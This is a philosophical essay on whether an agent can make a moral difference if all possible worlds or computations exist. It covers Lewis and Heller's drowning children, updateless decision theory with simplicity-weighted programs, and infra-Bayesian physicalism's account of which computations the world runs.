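*What Would Lewis Do?* discusses a possible tension in Lewis's thought. He called consequentialism "all wrong as everyday ethics", but he held a fairly standard theory of rational action, on which agents maximize expected value. The two are compatible if what an agent maximizes can depend on who and where the agent is. Instead of assigning each outcome o a single utility U(o), Lewis can use U(o, i), the utility of the outcome from the position of person i. Two worlds can then contribute equally to the total T and still differ in utility for Smith, because in one of them Smith is a murderer.

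### The drowning children

Mark Heller's 2003 paper *The Immorality of Modal Realism* tries to show that the boundary between worlds cannot matter this much morally. Cresswell quotes its two main cases. In the first, a child called Righty is drowning, and only Roz can row out to save her, which Roz could easily do. Obviously Roz must save her, and Heller says any metaphysical theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

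The second case adds the distant planet Faarov, where a child called Lefty is drowning in front of a colonist called Lisa. Roz and Lisa are in identical brain states before they choose. If either chooses to save the child in front of her, an electron in her brain goes into a spin-up state, which leads to the rescue. If she chooses not to, it goes into a spin-down state. The two electrons are paired so that the laws of nature ensure they end up in opposite states. Whatever Roz does, one child will live and one will drown. Heller thinks Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty. He argues that modal realism puts everyone in this position all the time. Since we clearly are obliged to save drowning children, he concludes that modal realism is false.

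The case is well designed because Roz has no causal influence on Faarov, yet her choice settles what happens there. If what happens there changes her obligation, a lack of causal influence is not enough to make distant people irrelevant. But Lefty and Righty are in the same world, so by Lewis's standard Lefty's death is one of the evils that Roz may care about. To extend the verdict to other worlds, Heller has to assume that a child in another world counts in the same way as a child on another planet, which Lewis denies.

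Cresswell replies that obligations depend on comparisons between worlds. He adapts an analysis from Fred Feldman, on which an agent ought to bring something about if it happens in some world open to the agent that is better than any open world where it doesn't happen. Roz should save Righty because a world where she does is better than any where she doesn't. The analysis doesn't require adding up the value of all the worlds, and it works the same way whether they are concrete or abstract.

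Cresswell also thinks Heller misreads modal realism. For a modal realist, "if I don't save her, my counterpart will" means only "if I don't save her, I might have", which gives Roz no excuse. If no counterpart saved the child, Roz could not have saved her either, and nobody could blame Roz for failing. Heller treats other worlds as remote regions of the actual one, which would make modal realism a claim about what the universe happens to contain.

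This second reply seems too quick. If "Righty might have drowned" means that a real child drowns somewhere, then possibilities contain suffering that most people never thought was there, and the new definition doesn't make it less painful. Cresswell allows that Lewis may be unable to distinguish other worlds from disconnected parts of this one, but thinks modal realism would then fail for that reason, with no need for a moral argument.

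Neither reply helps a computationalist who believes in plenitude. Tegmark's hypothesis, dust theory and Schmidhuber's unlimited computer are claims about what exists, and their supporters do not offer them as definitions of "possible". Cresswell concedes that if modal realism were a hypothesis about what is actual, it would have the moral consequences that its critics describe. Under the analysis of obligation, too, the agent at the button has no obligation to press if plenitude makes every outcome equally good.

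*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (Hill 2022) defends Lewis by questioning the premise that your act makes no difference to the total. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either or both of two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. Taking only the second box is good evidence that it holds the million. But your choice cannot change what is in it, so whatever it contains, you get $1,000 more by taking both. Lewis recommended taking both because he thought only what an act causes should count.

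Hill applies this reasoning to the drowning child. If your counterpart saves a child, saving yours makes the total saved two instead of one. If your counterpart lets a child drown, saving yours makes the total one instead of none. Either way, you do better by saving the child. You can infer what your counterpart does from your own choice, but your choice doesn't influence it.

Heller thinks that what matters is what your act makes inevitable, not what it causes. Hill compares this with an argument by John Leslie about a traveller who finds that what looks like a huge mirror is the boundary with a symmetrical half of the universe, where a double copies the traveller's every movement. If the traveller wants to kill a bird on the far side, throwing a stone on the near side is as good a method as any. People who find Leslie persuasive should probably agree with Heller, though Hill doesn't claim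 to know which side is right about Newcomb's problem.

Hill's reasoning also needs outcomes in which both children live or both drown. A predictor could make a mistake, but modal realism guarantees that a child lives in one world and drowns in the other, so these outcomes are impossible. Hill answers that we can still ask which impossible situation is closest to the truth, and that it is one in which you act differently and your counterpart does not. Philosophers do sometimes reason this way, as when a materialist asks how things would be if dualism were true, but it is a complicated way to justify saving a drowning child.

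Vacchablogga's *Deriving an 'is' from an 'ought'* (2024) objects that Heller's argument derives a claim about what exists from a moral claim. The argument is valid, and there is no obvious rule against using a firm moral belief as evidence. But Kristie Miller uses the same debate to illustrate reasoning in the opposite direction, from a picture of the world and an ethical theory to a conclusion about which actions are right. Someone with strong independent evidence for plenitude could just as well respond to Heller's argument by giving up the obligation.

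### Which instance is hers?

Lewis's reply works only if "my world" refers to a single world. For Lewis it does, because each person inhabits only one. If Roz and an exact duplicate of her in another world both say "my world", they are two speakers, and each refers to her own world.

A computationalist who says that she is one particular run of a program can copy this. But many computationalists count identical computations as one thing, because they share the same pattern and the pattern is what matters. Suppose two worlds have had the same history until now, and in each a woman is deciding whether to press a button meant to make a computer run GOOD. The button will work in one world, but in the other a chance event in the wiring is about to make it start BAD instead. The computation in her head has been the same in both. If identical computations are one thing, she is one woman who is in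 both worlds, and the phrase "my world" does not specify which of them she means.

Adams's second objection to Lewis raises almost exactly this problem for predictions. Adams writes that people will actually land on Mars by 2100, and then writes that they will not. Suppose the same writing occurs in many worlds with the same past, and people reach Mars by then in only some of them. If "actually" means "in the world where this writing occurs", neither prediction is true, because there is no single such world. If it means "in some world where this writing occurs", both are true. Lewis could instead say that each prediction is true in some of the worlds and false in others, but then the writer has no reason to make one rather than the other, because the writer is in all of those worlds in exactly the same way. Adams expects Lewis to reply that no person or event is in more than one world, but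 a computationalist who merges identical computations can't give that reply.

Merging also makes it harder to predict anything. *Existence, consciousness, and ethics* (Damgaard, 2024) points out that if all brains carrying out the same computation count as one observer, then in a large enough multiverse every possible experience happens exactly once. Seeing a dropped ball bounce off a table is one experience, and seeing it pass through the table is another, so the two would be equally likely. This conclusion assumes that every experience has the same weight. Unequal weights would avoid it, but we could no longer justify them by saying that the bounce happens in more places.

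So she may prefer to count runs separately, but it is not always clear how many runs there are. Damgaard describes two identical neural networks that run at different times. Someone makes them run simultaneously, moves them until they almost touch, and links their neurons more and more tightly until they work as one network. There seem to be two experiences at the start and one at the end, with no obvious point at which the number changes.

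### What she could add

To use Lewis's reply, she needs something that ties her concern to one instance. The simplest candidate is location. If she cares about whatever runs on the planet where her own brain is, she has a reason to press the button. But she would then prefer an outcome in which GOOD runs nearby and BAD runs in a remote place to one in which their locations are swapped, even though the same computations run the same number of times in both. Her values therefore depend on something other than facts about computations. She can still say that the material is irrelevant, since a nearby brain and a nearby chip count equally. But she loses the independence from physical theory that attracted Kosoy and Appel to computationalism, because she now needs a theory of physics to define "nearby". Numbers have no location, so this restriction also excludes everything that exists only as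 mathematics.

She could instead care only about the computations that her acts can affect. This fits the earlier defence of Lewis against Smart, since it excuses her only from helping people she can't help. Suppose that BAD is running on two computers, one in front of her and one so far away that no signal will ever reach it. If she counts the two runs as one computation, she achieves nothing by switching off the near computer, because BAD still runs. To have a reason to switch it off, she must count the runs separately. The distant run then hardly matters to her decision, because as long as it continues whatever she does, it adds the same amount to every option, at least if the totals are finite. So an impartial computationalist who counts runs can often act as if she cared only about what she can affect. Heller's paired electrons are an exception, because what happens beyond her reach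 in that case varies with her choice.

People on discussion forums have put Lewis's reply in similar terms. For example, the *Strong substrate independence* thread includes advice to worry about access instead of existence. *Pluralistic Existence in Many Many-Worlds*, a forum post that compares about ten kinds of multiverse, considers a nearly opposite idea. The post treats a causal connection to oneself as too strict a test of reality, and suggests that to call a place real may be to say that "I should care about what takes place there". This idea can't tell people which places to care about, because they would have to know that already to know which places are real.

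A comment on the post applies the problem to Tegmark's hypothesis. If all mathematical structures exist, deciding to do good to someone doesn't change the whole, and the opposite decision is still made elsewhere in it. The commenter suggests that deciding changes only where in the whole "you" are. This resembles Lewis's account of desire, and it reasonably describes someone who wants to win a lottery. It is less attractive as a reason for Roz to row out to the child. She would be choosing to be the person with the rescued child beside her, but the same number of children would drown.

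The remaining option is partial concern, giving some computations more weight because of how they are related to her. Most people care more about themselves and their friends than about strangers. A computationalist can describe such relations without mentioning places or materials, for example by caring most about programs that take her own program's output as input. This leaves her computationalism largely intact, but she has to give up impartiality. Two people with the same evidence and the same theory of mind may now rank outcomes in opposite ways, and the misery in BAD counts for less if the person in it is a stranger.

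Partial concern of this kind also doesn't help her identify which run of her program is hers. If plenitude is true, her friends' happy lives already exist, along with their unhappy ones, so merely wanting the happy ones to exist gives her no reason to act. She has a reason to act only if she also cares how her friends' programs respond to what she does and has some control over her own program's output.

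## Can an agent still make a difference to computations that already exist?

Mathematics fixes what every program returns, including the program that decides whether to press the button. Under updateless decision theory, an agent still chooses the output of its own program, and with it everything that depends on that output.

### Choosing what a program returns

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that can read its own source code, S, and must choose an output string Y given a string X that records its memories and sensory data. "Run S" doesn't answer how it should choose, because the question is what S should be.

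Dai starts with consequences inside mathematics. One program calls another when it passes it an input and uses the output, as a payroll program might call a smaller program to work out the tax. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with X receives Y, and its later steps may depend on Y. Some programs depend on S without calling it. If another program S′ always returns the same output as S, choosing an output for S also settles the output of S′. Similarly, someone who works out what one pocket calculator will show for 17 × 23 also knows what a calculator of a different make will show, although no signal passes between them.

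The physical universe is one more program, which calls S wherever the agent occurs in it. Let W be the program for the world in which the agent faces the button. W follows its laws until the agent has to decide, then calls S with a description of the button. If S returns "press", W continues with GOOD, the happy life. If S returns "leave", W continues with BAD, the miserable one. W exists whatever the agent does, but what happens in it depends on what S returns.

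S returns its word because of the comparison it makes, even though mathematics has already settled which word that is. Similarly, a chess program's move follows from its code and the position, but the program makes that move only because the alternatives scored lower. If the agent reasons that deliberation is pointless because its output is fixed, and so does nothing, that reasoning also produces an output. The output that mathematics fixes is then "leave", the worse of the two, and W continues with BAD.

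In the formal restatement given in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011), each program has a set of histories that it might produce, "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". "Might" expresses ignorance here, because only one history of W is mathematically possible, but the agent cannot rule out the other until it has finished deciding.

It is harder to say what would follow if S returned "leave" when it actually returns "press". That supposition is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic a falsehood implies everything, including that leaving the button alone leads to GOOD. Dai gives the agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that is supposed to form sensible beliefs about the consequences of each choice, but he admits that how to do this is an open problem. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky summarizes a similar theory as choosing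 as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation, but the words "as though" leave the same problem open.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) describes another close relative of Dai's theory as a search. Given a computable description of the environment, the agent tries every policy program in it and picks the one that yields the most utility. This replaces a false supposition about S with true statements about other programs, since a program that returns "leave" would lead to BAD if it were put in S's place. But the description has to mark every place where the agent's output matters, including places like S′, and finding them is a large part of the original problem.

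Dai's agent has preferences about how programs go. It has a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and a utility function over lists of execution histories, where E₁ is the full record of the steps of P₁, E₂ the record of P₂, and so on. For each output Y, the agent estimates how likely each list of histories is. It then returns the output for which this sum is highest:

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …).

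The probabilities express uncertainty about what the programs do, not about which of them exist. So the formula still works if they all exist.

The agent's control can extend to events it will never see. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a powerful being named Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. For an agent that considers only this history, paying just loses $100. Dai's agent gives the heads and tails histories a weight of one half each. If it begins with $100 and Omega never errs, paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Paying is still better as long as Omega predicts either answer correctly more than 50.5 per cent of the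 time. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not discard the tails history when it learns that the coin landed heads.

Dai applies the theory to Tegmark's multiverse. An agent there would "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least those parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. The agent can't affect whether 17 is prime, but whether W contains a happy life or a miserable one may depend on its decision. Dai suggests Tegmark's multiverse as the default setting for decision theory because we cannot rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and because we may care about some of them directly, even if they do not exist physically. In a later discussion he maintained that rational choice is possible in such a multiverse as long as the agent gives some structures more weight than others.

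### Programs with the answer written in

A believer in plenitude can accept all this and still say that the agent achieves nothing. Let G be a program just like W, except that where W calls S, G uses the fixed word "press". Let B be a similar program that uses "leave". W has the same history as G if the agent presses the button, and the same history as B if the agent leaves it alone. But G and B both exist, so the good history occurs in G and the bad one in B either way, and the set of histories is the same whatever the agent does.

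We can answer this rejoinder by weighting programs by their length. Suppose W is 20 bits long and G and B are 25 bits each, with the extra five bits describing the exception. Real programs would be far longer. A universal prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so W has 32 times the weight of either G or B. Let the good history be worth 1 and the bad history 0.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight, in units of 2⁻²⁵ | History if the agent presses | History if the agent leaves |
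|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, which calls the agent | 20 | 32 | Good | Bad |
| G, with "press" written in | 25 | 1 | Good | Good |
| B, with "leave" written in | 25 | 1 | Bad | Bad |
| Total value | | | 33 | 1 |

Pressing yields 33 × 2⁻²⁵ and leaving yields 1 × 2⁻²⁵, although each column contains exactly one kind of good history and one kind of bad history.

The ratio of 33 to 1 depends on setting the value of the bad history at zero. With the earlier values of +10 and −10, pressing yields 330 − 10 = 320 units and leaving yields 10 − 330 = −320. In both versions, G and B add the same amount to the value of each act, so they cannot affect which act is better. This would be true even if G and B were only 10 bits long and each had 1,024 times the weight of W. The agent would then control only a tiny part of the total but would still have a reason to press.

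The first premise of the argument against optimizing is that the value of an outcome depends only on which computations exist. The agent in the table rejects this premise, because it cares what happens in the programs W, G and B, which exist whatever it does. The argument also fails if we count histories instead of programs. The set of histories is constant, but the weight of the good history rises from 1 unit to 33 when the agent presses. If the weights on histories were fixed, pressing would not change the total value. The agent is still a computationalist about value, since everything it cares about is a fact about computations.

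A computationalist who counts identical computations as one may object to adding the weights of W and G, since the same history occurs in both. She could instead give each history only the weight of the shortest program that produces it. The good history would then have a weight of 32 units if she presses and 1 if she doesn't, so she still has good reason to press. But if she weights a history by something internal to it, such as how happy the people in it are, its weight won't depend on which programs produce it, and pressing will change nothing.

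If there were only three programs, counting them without weights would also favour pressing, since two would contain the good history instead of one. But plenitude includes infinitely many programs for each history, because adding an idle instruction always gives another, so the good history occurs infinitely often whatever the agent does. Weights with a finite sum avoid this problem, though the total value may still be infinite. If for every n some program of n bits had weight 2⁻ⁿ and contained 2ⁿ happy lives, each of these programs would contribute 1, and their sum would be infinite. The simplest remedy is to limit how much any one history can be worth. David Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, puts a similar limit on each part of his concern, so that learning of a hundred times as many stars would not make the universe matter a hundred times as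 much.

The rejoinder becomes much stronger if the other program calls the agent and then does the opposite. Let M be a program like W that gives the agent the same evidence, but continues with BAD if S returns "press" and with GOOD if S returns "leave". G and B contribute the same amount to both acts, but M does not. If M is 25 bits long, adding it to the table changes the totals to 33 for pressing and 2 for leaving. If M is 20 bits long, both totals are 33 and the agent has no reason to press. This is like Heller's case of the two drowning children, where saving one ensures that the other drowns. If M were shorter than W, the agent should leave the button alone.

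So giving W any positive weight is enough to respond to the objection about programs with the answer written in. To deal with M, the agent also needs a reason to give W more weight than a program in which buttons do the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

### Where do the weights come from?

Probabilities are weights on possible worlds, and in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* Dai considers four accounts of what these weights might mean. First, they might express beliefs about which world is real, if only one is. But then it seems arbitrary which world that is, and we are very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. Second, they might express beliefs about which world one is in, if all are real. But before making any observations, nobody has a reason to favour one world over another, and the weights can't all be equal. Third, they might measure how real each world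 is, or fourth, how much one cares about each world.

If weights measure reality, then an agent who presses the button makes the good history exist to a greater degree. This is close to what a computationalist originally wanted. But it's difficult to say what it would mean for BAD to be 32 times as real in one program as in another. The person in BAD would have the same thoughts and say the same things at any weight, so nobody could detect the difference. Dai adds that we know nothing about any process that distributes degrees of reality, so we have no basis for estimating them.

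Scott Garrabrant, who posted as Coscott in 2014, preferred the account in terms of concern. On his view, all mathematical universes exist and none is more real than another, but he cares more about the simple ones. Benya (2014) replied to him in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, and Garrabrant defended his position in the comments. He denied that he was favouring some universes unfairly. We can picture each universe as an infinite string of bits that begins with a description of a machine, followed by random bits that the machine may or may not read. One string in 2²⁰ begins with the code for W, and one in 2²⁵ begins with the code for G. If we care equally about all the strings, we therefore care 32 times as much about W as about G.

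Many of these strings, however, differ only in bits that the machine never reads, so they contain exactly the same events. Garrabrant admits to feeling that a million copies of one good thing are worth less than a million different good things, but he suspects that this feeling is a mistake that comes from applying intuitions about a single universe to universes that never interact. Someone who counts identical computations as one cannot give that reply. For her, all the strings beginning with W that differ only in unread bits are one computation, so their share of all the strings gives her no reason to care more about it. She needs another reason to favour W over G or M.

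Tegmark's problem with languages also arises here, because M is shorter than W in some programming languages. Defenders of universal priors reply that switching languages changes the weights by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, objects that people have to decide before they have that much evidence. The agent at the button also has to decide before then.

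Dai thinks every choice of initial weights is arbitrary to some extent. This is his main reason for leaning towards the view that the weights express how much we care, since people's values may be arbitrary but a claim about reality should not be. He considers whether evolution could have given us suitable weights, but replies that evolution would itself have been learning from evidence, so the same question arises about its starting point. He also grants that treating the weights as concern may just add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

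A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if the weights are up to us, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes our way. Dai replied that we don't care only about those worlds, just as we don't change our utility functions to give everything infinite utility. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real and you still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, you probably already care more about simple worlds. This shows that people can't adopt weights at will, but not that someone who really did care only about worlds where everything goes their way would be making a mistake. Dai seems willing to accept this, since he leaves the choice of initial weights to moral philosophy.

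Kokotajlo, another commenter on Benya's post, raised the more serious objection that weights of concern can rescue any theory. Suppose you believe that every physically possible thing happens somewhere, and also that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. Then infinitely many copies of you live in solar systems with such a teapot. If you give those copies most of the weight, you can act on your belief in the teapot and never admit an error. Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between this and his own procedure, but said that from his point of view simple worlds really are more important, just as killing really is bad. Kokotajlo replied that the theory then gets no credit for recommending normal behaviour. If two groups favoured different weights and so expected different results from a huge particle collider, the experiment could not settle their dispute, because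 the losers would say that they had turned out to live in a world they cared less about.

Kokotajlo's charge is a good objection to anyone who offers weights of concern as evidence for plenitude. It is much weaker here, because the argument against optimizing assumes plenitude and claims that an agent would then have no reason to prefer any act over another. One coherent set of weights that gives the agent such a reason is enough to refute that claim, even if other sets are equally coherent.

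It is less clear that anyone's concern follows description length. Benya imagines that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse of all mathematical structures, none more real than another. Given plenitude, this happens in some universe. If describing the event takes 40 extra bits, that universe has about a trillionth of the weight of the same universe without the voice, so planning for it would be silly. Benya cares less about such a universe, but not that much less. Dai comments on the post that a finite brain can't distribute its concern in a way that differs too much from some universal prior. Such a prior may therefore look reasonable to us even if it expresses the wrong values.

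Matolcsi rejects Garrabrant's weights altogether. He finds them about as compelling as weights based on how dramatic each universe is, with 1/2 for the most dramatic, 1/4 for the next, and so on. He also suspects that simplicity appeals to us only because we have already seen physics succeed, which would mean that a simplicity prior relies on evidence it is supposed to precede. He doubts that you would walk away from a voice in a burning bush that told you this was the most just and merciful of worlds, full of spirits and miracles, because you had decided to care only about simple worlds.

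Yet Matolcsi acts almost as if he cared only about simple worlds. He puts about 0.1 per cent of his concern on mathematical simplicity and the rest on qualities such as drama and beauty. But our world looks simple, so he can serve those other concerns only if acting in a simple-looking world is somehow the best way to do it. He gives this possibility a weight of 0.1 per cent, then cuts it to a quarter of that, about 0.025 per cent, because the story is contrived. Simplicity itself keeps its 0.1 per cent, so the other concerns make up only about a fifth of his influence. Further discounts reduce this share to about 1 per cent. Matolcsi says the numbers are more or less made up, but they illustrate how agents with very different initial concerns can end up acting alike, because each can act only where its observations occur. This doesn't help against M, where the agent's observations are the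 same as in W.

### When concern and probability agree

Someone who rejects plenitude can use the same weights as ordinary probabilities. Suppose there are n possible universes, and act a would lead to outcome oᵢ(a) in universe i. If only one universe exists, and universe i has probability pᵢ of being the one, the expected utility of the act is

EU(a) = Σ pᵢ · u(oᵢ(a)).

If all n universes exist, and the agent gives universe i a degree of concern wᵢ, the value of the act is

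V(a) = Σ wᵢ · u(oᵢ(a)).

If wᵢ = pᵢ for every i, the two sums are the same for every act. For example, an agent who thinks that exactly one of W, G and B exists might give them probabilities of 32/34, 1/34 and 1/34. Pressing then has an expected utility of 33/34 and leaving has 1/34, the same ratio as before. An agent with these weights has equally good reason to press the button whether or not plenitude is true.

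An example of Dai's shows that this also holds for learning from experience. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Dai's agent considers all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of the balls and maximizes its average score across them. Its best answer is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. Someone who believed that there was only one order, but didn't know which, would give the same answers.

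The agent never revises its weights. After a red ball, it can ignore the orders that start with white because its next answer doesn't affect them. Someone who updates in the usual way gives those orders a probability of zero and scales up the others, which multiplies the value of every answer by the same factor. The two methods lead to different choices only in cases like Omega's, where an answer given in one history affects another.

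The equivalence requires value to be additive, as Dai states. This means that what happens in one universe adds the same amount to the total whatever happens in the others. If an agent's preferences about one universe don't depend on what happens in the others, a probability distribution and a utility function over single histories can represent those preferences. Otherwise, the agent needs a utility function over whole lists of histories.

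Suppose there are two possible universes of equal weight, each with one remaining copy of a poem. The agent can give the poem basic protection, which saves it only in the first universe, or thorough protection, which saves it in both but reduces the total value by 0.1. The agent values the poem's survival somewhere at 1, however many copies survive. If both universes exist, basic protection is worth 1 and thorough protection 0.9, so the agent should choose basic protection. If only one exists, and each is equally likely to be the one, basic protection is worth 0.5 and thorough protection is still worth 0.9, so the agent should choose thorough protection. An agent that values each survival separately, at a weight of 1/2, values basic protection at 0.5 and thorough protection at 0.9 in both cases, so it always chooses thorough protection.

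Risk aversion has a similar effect, as Garrabrant points out. Suppose one act produces 100 happy lives in one of the two universes and none in the other, and a second act produces 36 in each. If both universes exist, neither act is risky, and the first produces more lives, 100 against 72. If only one exists, an agent that values lives by the square root of their number averages 5 from the first act and 6 from the second, so it prefers the second.

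Computationalists who count identical experiences as one face the same issue within a single universe. Matolcsi illustrates it with the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. At each waking she can choose between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If every piece counts, the coin gives her 1/2 a piece on average and the random number gives her p/2 + 2p/2, so she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is no better than eating it once, what matters is the chance of eating it at least once. She is then indifferent when

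1/2 = p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2,

which makes p about 0.38. Her evidence about the coin is the same in both cases, but her betting odds depend on whether a repeated experience adds value.

Given plenitude, an agent whose utility depends only on whether something exists anywhere has nothing left to optimize, and weights don't change that. If it wants there to be at least one happy life, G already contains one. If it wants nobody anywhere to live through BAD, it will fail because of B.

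## Why do physicalist theories ask which computations are run?

An agent that values only the computations that physical processes run has a good reason to press the button, even if plenitude is true. This reply requires an exact account of when a physical process runs a computation. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) contains one. Roughly, in their account, the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program returned something else.

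Kosoy and Appel were trying to work out how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of, not to answer the argument that nothing is left to optimize. Standard theories treat the agent and its environment as separate and exchanging actions and observations, so a hypothesis has to predict what the agent will observe. But physics describes particles and fields, not the pixels of a camera, so each hypothesis needs extra "bridge rules" that translate the physics into observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview on an AI research podcast, Filan asked why these rules matter, and Kosoy described someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might then suspect that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel is black. To a physicist this is absurd, because the camera is one object among countless others. But an agent that describes everything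 in pixels can state the hypothesis very briefly, so a preference for simple hypotheses does little to rule it out.

A physicalist agent starts instead with a description of the whole world from no particular point of view. It then looks for itself in that world by working out whether the world runs its program, and on which inputs. If a hypothesis implies that the world runs the program on the input "a red room", then the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. So a physicalist agent has to ask which computations the world runs before any question about value comes up.

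### Computational universes and physical states

The theory begins with a finite set R of programs, each with its input included, and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A computational universe, y, gives every program in R an output, and Γ is the set of all the ways of doing this:

Γ = Σ^R.

If there are two programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one is mathematically correct. Γ includes the others because the agent doesn't have time to work out every output and has to reason about possibilities it can't yet exclude. In a larger Γ, 7 × 9 might be 63 in one element and 42 in another. Each element also assigns an output to programs that never stop. This is harmless because nothing in the physical world could ever conflict with it.

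Every element of Γ assigns an output to each of the programs GOOD and BAD, whether or not any machine runs them. The theory is therefore compatible with everything a Platonist says about programs, but Γ alone contains no information about which programs the world runs.

The physical side of the theory is a set Φ of possible physical states. Each state x is a complete history of the world, as some theory of physics describes it. One hypothesis may use histories of particles for Φ, and another may use histories of fields. A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ × Φ, the set of all pairs (y, x). Because the belief is joint, it can represent the number on a calculator's screen as being the same as the output of a certain program, which separate beliefs about the program and the screen could not do.

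### Uncertainty without a single probability

The theory represents the agent's uncertainty as Knightian, with a set of probability distributions where most theories use one. The agent judges each option by its expected cost under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and an agent must either pay a fee of 6 or accept a bet that costs 10 if the output is 1 and nothing if it is 0. An agent with a single distribution that gives each output a probability of 1/2 expects to lose 5 on the bet, so it accepts. If the set instead contains every distribution, the worst one for the bet makes output 1 certain, so the expected cost is 10 and the agent pays the fee. If the set contains only distributions that give output 1 a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the worst expected cost is 5, and the agent accepts the bet.

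This way of choosing seems pessimistic, but it guarantees that the agent's expected loss is no greater than the worst case it calculated, as long as the true distribution is in the set. Kosoy told Filan that averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because the average is a single distribution, and in general nothing guarantees good results when the world doesn't match it. An agent that is a small part of the world can't hold a complete model of it, so it should expect such mismatches.

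The theory also allows the weights in a distribution to add up to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel call an assignment of this kind a contribution. Formally, Θ is a set of contributions on Γ × Φ. It contains every mixture of its members and every contribution that is smaller than one of them, and it includes its own boundary. For a loss function L that is never negative, the worst-case expected loss is

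Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(y, x) · L(y, x).

Knightian uncertainty also helps explain how an agent can suppose that its program returns something it doesn't, a problem Dai left open. Before the agent decides, its belief includes contributions on which its program returns "press" and others on which it returns "leave". To suppose that the program returns "leave", the agent discards every contribution that gives any weight to "press" and evaluates the rest. This isn't contradictory, because the agent hadn't ruled out either output. But if its hypothesis about how the world depends on the program is wrong, the consequences it finds may be wrong too.

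### What the physical world settles

The manifest facts, α, are the set of computational universes compatible with the entire physical history of the world. If a program has the same output in all of them, the history implies that output, and the world runs the program.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every computational universe in α, the world runs the multiplication. If the answer is 16 in one of them and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer. In such a world, nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

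The smaller α is, the more the world runs. If α is the whole of Γ, the world runs nothing, and if α has only one element, the world runs everything in R. In between, α may not correspond to a list of programs. For example, with two programs that each return 0 or 1, α might be {00, 11}. The physical history then shows that the outputs are equal but not what they are, so the world runs neither program.

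A history can also determine part of a program's output without including a run of the program. Someone who reads the opening conditions of BAD may be able to tell, without running it, that the simulated life will be miserable. So it is better to treat BAD's output as a complete record of that life than as the single digit it prints at the end. Otherwise, a world in which somebody had reliably guessed the digit might count as running BAD.

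The set α records whether the world runs a program, not how often, so an agent that relies on α can't count two runs of BAD separately. Kosoy defended this to Filan with an argument much like Damgaard's about the two neural networks that gradually merge. She asked whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors holds one copy of an AI or two, and concluded that the number of copies is not well defined. Such cases show that the boundary between one copy and two is vague, but many vague distinctions still have clear cases, and two servers in different rooms could be one of them.

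### What the loss depends on

A physicalist agent's loss function takes a pair (y, α), where y must be an element of α because the correct outputs can't conflict with what the physical world shows. With two programs that each return 0 or 1, there are four choices of y, and each belongs to eight subsets of Γ, so the loss function assigns a number to 32 pairs.

This is an exact version of computationalist value. Earlier we wrote the value of an act a as f(E(a)), where E(a) is the set of computations that exist if the agent performs a. Kosoy and Appel replace that set with a pair consisting of the outputs of programs and the facts about which programs the world runs. The pair doesn't include the material that runs the programs.

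Making the loss depend on x, the physical state, is difficult because Φ changes from one physical theory to the next. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and then learns that the world consists of quantum fields. Its loss function is defined in terms of paperclips, but the new Φ doesn't include them. The agent could require every hypothesis to include a translation from its own Φ into a fixed vocabulary of paperclips, but the translation would be another bridge rule and would bring back the problem of the towel. Adding a rule that the constants of nature change when all the paperclips are red would make a hypothesis only slightly longer, although the rule is absurd as physics. Γ does not have this problem, because 7 × 9 is the same multiplication whether the world is made of particles or strings.

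An agent of this kind that wants paperclips therefore has to want certain computations. It chooses a theory of physics in which it can define a paperclip, then wants the world to run simulations, in that theory, of worlds that contain many paperclips. An ordinary physical paperclip counts only if the world that contains it runs such a computation. Filan asked about a quantum world containing a computer that simulates a classical world, and a classical world containing a computer that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy accepted that the loss function can't really distinguish them. An agent also can't want chairs if the underlying physics is classical and sofas if it is quantum. This is strange, but anyone who holds that the material doesn't matter has already accepted most of it.

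A loss function that depended only on y could not favour a world because of what it runs, since GOOD and BAD have the same outputs whether or not a world runs them. The agent also needs α to predict a policy's consequences, because they depend on which inputs the world runs its program on. y gives the program's output on every input but doesn't show which inputs occur.

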